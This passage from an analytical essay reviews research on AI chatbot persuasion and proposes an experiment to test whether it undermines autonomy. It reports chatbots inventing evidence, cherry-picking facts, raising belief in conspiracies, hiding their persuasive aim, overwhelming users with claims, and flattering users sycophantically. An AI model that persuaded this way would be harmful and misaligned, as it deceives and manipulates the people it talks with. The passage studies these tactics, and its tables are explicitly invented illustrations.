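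### What durability can show

Two months gives someone time to think about a belief, discuss it and look it up. If they still hold it then, that is some evidence that they accept it on reflection. Susser and colleagues require only that people could reflect on and endorse their reasons, not that they do so every time.

The evidence is weak, though, if the subject never came up again or if the person never learned how they came to hold the belief. In the Hong Kong experiment, changes in moral judgments lasted two weeks, and the researchers had not told participants that the chatbot would try to change those judgments. Researchers can't tell from a follow-up rating whether someone thought the arguments over and agreed or simply kept the new opinion. False beliefs can also persist, sometimes after a correction.

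Fading is just as ambiguous, since people can weigh honest arguments carefully and later forget them or hear better ones from the other side.

The durability of a belief change helps in judging how much harm or good a conversation did, because a person has more chances to act on a false belief that lasts a year than on one that lasts an hour. But durability is weak evidence of whether the AI led the person to the belief fairly.

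Follow-up surveys could be more informative if they also asked people why they held the belief and what would change their mind. But forgetting the reason would not prove that anything had gone wrong, since most people believe smoking causes cancer without being able to describe a study that shows it.

### What accuracy can show

Accuracy is the most useful of the three measures, because persuading someone with evidence known to be false is wrong on almost any account of manipulation. But people can be persuaded of a false conclusion with accurate claims, or of a true one with inaccurate claims.

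| | The conclusion is true | The conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The claims are true** | The person may have learned something in the ordinary way | The person may have been misled by what the AI left out |
| **Some claims are invented** | The person reaches a true belief by bad means | The person is deceived |

Suppose a chatbot convinces someone that a vaccine is safe by inventing a clinical trial. The vaccine is safe, so a survey would record a more accurate belief. But the person can't defend the belief with real evidence, and if they discover that the trial never happened, they may reject the vaccine and distrust honest sources later.

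In the opposite case, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even after researchers told it to be accurate. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that can make a model's persuasion harmful.

Every speaker has to leave something out, so selecting facts can't be wrong in itself. But a chatbot's need to choose some facts doesn't excuse choosing them to mislead. Noggle answers a similar defence of framing with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but isn't excused for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. One practical test of whether a chatbot has misled people this way is whether they would change their minds again if they saw what it had omitted.

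Inaccuracy also doesn't prove manipulation. In the 2025 British experiments, about a fifth of the claims were inaccurate, although hardly any of the models were told to make things up. A person who repeats an error in good faith can leave the listener with a false belief without manipulating them, at least on theories that require intent. On Klenk's account, whoever built or deployed the system could still be at fault for trying to persuade people without enough concern for the truth.

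Comparing opinion changes with those in a deliberative poll has a similar weakness because very different processes can produce the same shift, as *DeliberationBench* acknowledges.

### Do more claims inform people or overwhelm them?

The link between claim density and persuasion has two different explanations. The encouraging one is that people respond to reasons. Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which sets it apart from deception. If that is what the AI is doing, a model that makes more claims gives people more reasons to inspect. This would explain why chatbots that can't use evidence are so bad at persuading people.

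The other explanation is overload. In the contests with human persuaders, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, including about 37 checkable claims. In a typical 14-minute conversation, that would be one claim every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check most of them while also reading and typing replies.

People may instead have assumed that anyone with so many facts must have a good case. That is a reasonable assumption about a human, who would struggle to find 37 facts to support a bad argument, but not about a model that can produce as many for either side.

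El-Sayed and colleagues argue that reasons don't count as rational persuasion if the listener can't understand them. Their examples are reasons given in a foreign language or in unintelligible technical terms, which they call manipulation "masked as rational persuasion". The same reasoning could apply to evidence that is clear but arrives faster than anyone could assess it.

Existing results fit both explanations. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write less and reply more slowly, it became less persuasive, but people had both fewer reasons to consider and more time to think. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the number and quality of claims independently. The table gives invented results, in points of belief change, for sound claims (true and relevant) and flawed claims (false or irrelevant).

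| Claims in the conversation | If people assess the claims | If people are overwhelmed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 sound claims | 8 | 8 |
| 24 sound claims | 12 | 12 |
| 6 flawed claims | 2 | 2 |
| 24 flawed claims | 2 | 10 |

The two explanations make the same prediction when all the AI's claims are sound, but they differ on whether adding flawed claims makes the AI more persuasive. In the invented example, adding 18 flawed claims has no effect if people assess them, but increases persuasion by 8 points if people are overwhelmed.

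To test whether participants were overwhelmed, researchers could also give some of them, chosen at random, more time and a search engine. If they had been overwhelmed, this should reduce the effect of the flawed claims much more than that of the sound ones. Researchers could also tell participants afterwards that one of the AI's claims was false. People who had relied on particular reasons should change their minds more if that claim was important than if it was minor.

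Both explanations could be partly right. A person might examine the first few claims carefully and then let the rest wash over them.

### Knowing what the AI is trying to do

If AI influence threatens autonomy because it is hidden, people should be better protected when they know what the AI is doing. Several experiments have tested this, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers disclosed.

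Telling people that a message came from an AI seems to have very little effect on how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some readers that an expert AI wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not reduce the effect. PsyPost, a psychology news site, cautions that the data come from 2024 and that the texts were deliberately factual, which may have made readers less suspicious of them.

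*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, tested labels in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. One group saw no label, and another saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI. For a third group, the card also revealed the chatbot's position, its persuasive method and its instruction to hide its aim.

Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. With the full disclosure, support rose by 6.3 points.

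The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI, but it does not require the kind of disclosure that worked in this experiment.

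A more general warning may also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present information selectively. The first experiment was about housing and used GPT-4.1. The second covered 15 political questions, used Grok 4.5, and added a group that also learned which side the AI would argue.

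Orchinik and Rand estimated that the warnings cut belief change by 48% (37% to 60%), averaging the percentage reductions across topics and conditions. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the result was 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The 8.4-point figure is very uncertain. The warnings evidently reduced belief change, but perhaps by less than 48%.

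A warning that named the AI's side was not clearly more effective than a general one. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced belief change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, each with a margin of error of more than 3 points. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are a target is not enough, and that they need to know who is trying to manipulate them, how and why. The general warning's apparent success is some evidence against this, although the experiment could have missed a useful benefit from the extra detail.

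The announcement in *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect on debunking, but that test could have missed a reduction almost as large as the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. The results may therefore not conflict. People may also resist an openly partisan chatbot on a policy question more than they resist a chatbot that corrects a factual error.

Warnings may be less useful against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust the chatbot slightly less. The warning did not significantly change how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A version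 adding that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being did not significantly change these judgments either.

Knowing about a bias is clearly not the same as being able to correct for it, but the study's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The two warnings made people feel less in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 SD, compared with reductions of 0.11 to 0.18 SD in trust. Both intervals extended to about 0.2 SD, beyond the 0.15 SD the researchers had chosen as the smallest effect of interest, so the warnings could have had a modest effect. Everyone talked with the flattering model, so the experiment can't show how much influence there was for the warnings to remove.

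Reducing persuasion does not always increase autonomy. A warning does not protect people if it makes them ignore good evidence from an honest chatbot. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is reassuring, but they did not test whether warned participants could still learn from accurate arguments.

The full disclosure in the British experiment has the same problem. People may have discounted the chatbot because they now understood that it was one-sided, or learning that it had orders to hide its aim may have made them distrust everything it wrote. The 6.3-point change that remained may be more interesting, because a hidden aim can't explain it when people had seen the chatbot's instructions.

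### Arguing back and noticing errors

People who raise objections during a conversation are at least testing the arguments against their views. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed everyday opinions, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more.

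Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, many described AI as having either no real opinions or fixed ones. If this explanation is right, an AI may have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its arguments.

However, Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and expert labels, and Ballot and colleagues found more persuasion when people thought their partner was human. People may feel freer to argue about exercise than about a conspiracy theory, where they expect the other person to know more. Tomaino's account also gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much arguing back mattered.

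Arguing back also does not always mean that someone is reasoning well. A person can object to everything because they dislike the conclusion, and a quiet participant may be thinking hard. In the British disclosure experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing, but they answered that question after giving their final opinion, so some may have described themselves as more resistant because they knew they had not changed their minds much.

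Researchers could more directly test the effect of arguing by asking randomly chosen participants to write their best objection before each reply. They could also check whether participants object to the AI's weak claims or just to the claims they dislike.

The ability to notice errors is closer to what epistemic autonomy requires. Participants in the contests with human persuaders showed almost no sign of noticing errors, but the researchers only asked them how strongly they felt the persuader had lied. A better test would be to show participants individual claims from their own conversations and ask which were false.

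The score would have to account for general suspicion. Suppose someone marks 60% of the false claims as false, but also 20% of the true ones, a difference of 40 percentage points. If a warning raises those figures to 80% and 40%, the difference is still 40 points. The person has become more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

Researchers should also test people on new claims they have not discussed with the AI. The 67 people in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* ended with more accurate beliefs but showed no lasting improvement on new claims.

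### Endorsing a belief after learning how it changed

People who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel "played", as Susser and colleagues put it. They realise they did not understand why they acted as they did. One direct test, then, is to tell people everything about how the AI tried to influence them and ask whether they still hold the new belief.

A full disclosure would include the AI's aim and instructions, its false claims and the important evidence it left out. If people still hold the belief after the disclosure, for reasons they can defend, the AI's influence probably did not depend on withholding this information, but it probably did if they give up the belief.

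Klenk and Hancock (2019) conclude in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still meet common definitions of autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people escape social expectations and live by their own goals. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends to train for a triathlon. She has reflected on her choices and fully endorses them, yet the app seems to have taken over too much of her life.

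More generally, Klenk and Hancock point out that whenever someone endorses a belief, we can ask how they came to endorse it, and manipulation could have entered at any stage. For example, a chatbot might change someone's standards for judging evidence, and the person would then use the new standards to approve of the change. Klenk and Hancock therefore want researchers to test whether technology reduces autonomy instead of inferring that it does from the presence of manipulation.

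Researchers could partly answer this objection by giving the same balanced evidence to a comparison group that never had the persuasive conversation. If both groups end up with the same average belief, the conversation has probably left little influence beyond what the evidence supports. If the persuaded group remains closer to the AI's position, the conversation is still affecting them after the disclosure.

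The corrections in the conspiracy experiments came close to this test. But the correcting AI was also trying to persuade people, so the result shows that another argument could reverse the effect of the first, not what people would have concluded by weighing the full evidence themselves.

### A protocol that combines the measures

An experiment could combine these measures using factual questions that researchers can answer but most people can't, such as whether a type of crime has become more common over 20 years. As in the conspiracy experiments, each participant would discuss a statement they had rated between 25 and 75 out of 100.

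The researchers would randomly vary four features of the conversation:

- whether the AI argues for the right answer or the wrong one
- whether all its claims are true or half are false
- whether it makes 6 claims or 24
- whether participants see its aim and instructions before the conversation or only afterwards

These choices produce 16 versions. They include an honest case for a true conclusion, a true conclusion supported by invented evidence, and a false conclusion supported only by carefully selected facts. Fact-checkers would prepare the claims in advance, and the model would have to build its replies around them. All conversations would be about the same length, so the model would explain each claim more fully when there are only six. Otherwise, any advantage of 24 claims could come from people reading more.

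About 4,800 people would take part in these conversations. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between how much the extra claims helped the all-true arguments and how much they helped the half-false ones. Another 1,200 people would read a balanced summary of the evidence instead of having a persuasive conversation. Everyone else would read the same summary at the end.

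The measurements would follow in this order:

1. Participants rate the statement before and just after the conversation, and earn a bonus for ratings closer to the truth. This gives them a reason not to agree merely out of politeness.
2. They describe in their own words what they think the AI was trying to do.
3. They identify which of a sample of the AI's claims were false. The score subtracts the share of true claims they wrongly reject from the share of false claims they catch.
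4. Coders who don't know which version each person received count the objections in the transcripts and note how many were aimed at false claims.
5. Participants learn the AI's full instructions, see its false claims corrected and read the balanced summary. They then rate the statement again, explain their answer and report whether they accept how the AI influenced them.
6. A month later, they rate and explain the statement again, and judge some new claims on a subject they have not discussed.

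Suppose higher ratings are closer to the truth and each group starts at an average of 50. People who heard the case for the wrong answer fall to 40, then rise to 63 after the full disclosure. People who only read the balanced summary end at 68. This 5-point gap would be evidence that the misleading conversation still influenced people after they had learned what was wrong with it. The experiment could detect a gap as small as about 2.5 points, and ratings taken a month later would show whether the 5-point gap had closed.

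The other measures would help explain such a gap. If people caught few false claims, and 24 half-false claims worked much better than six, overload would be a likely cause. If they caught the false claims but the gap was just as large when every claim was true, the AI's selection of facts would be a better explanation. If seeing the AI's aim beforehand weakened the misleading arguments but not the honest ones, disclosure would have helped people tell the two apart instead of making them reject everything.

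Like the conspiracy experiments, the protocol could not measure how long false beliefs last without correction, because everyone would receive the full disclosure on the same day.
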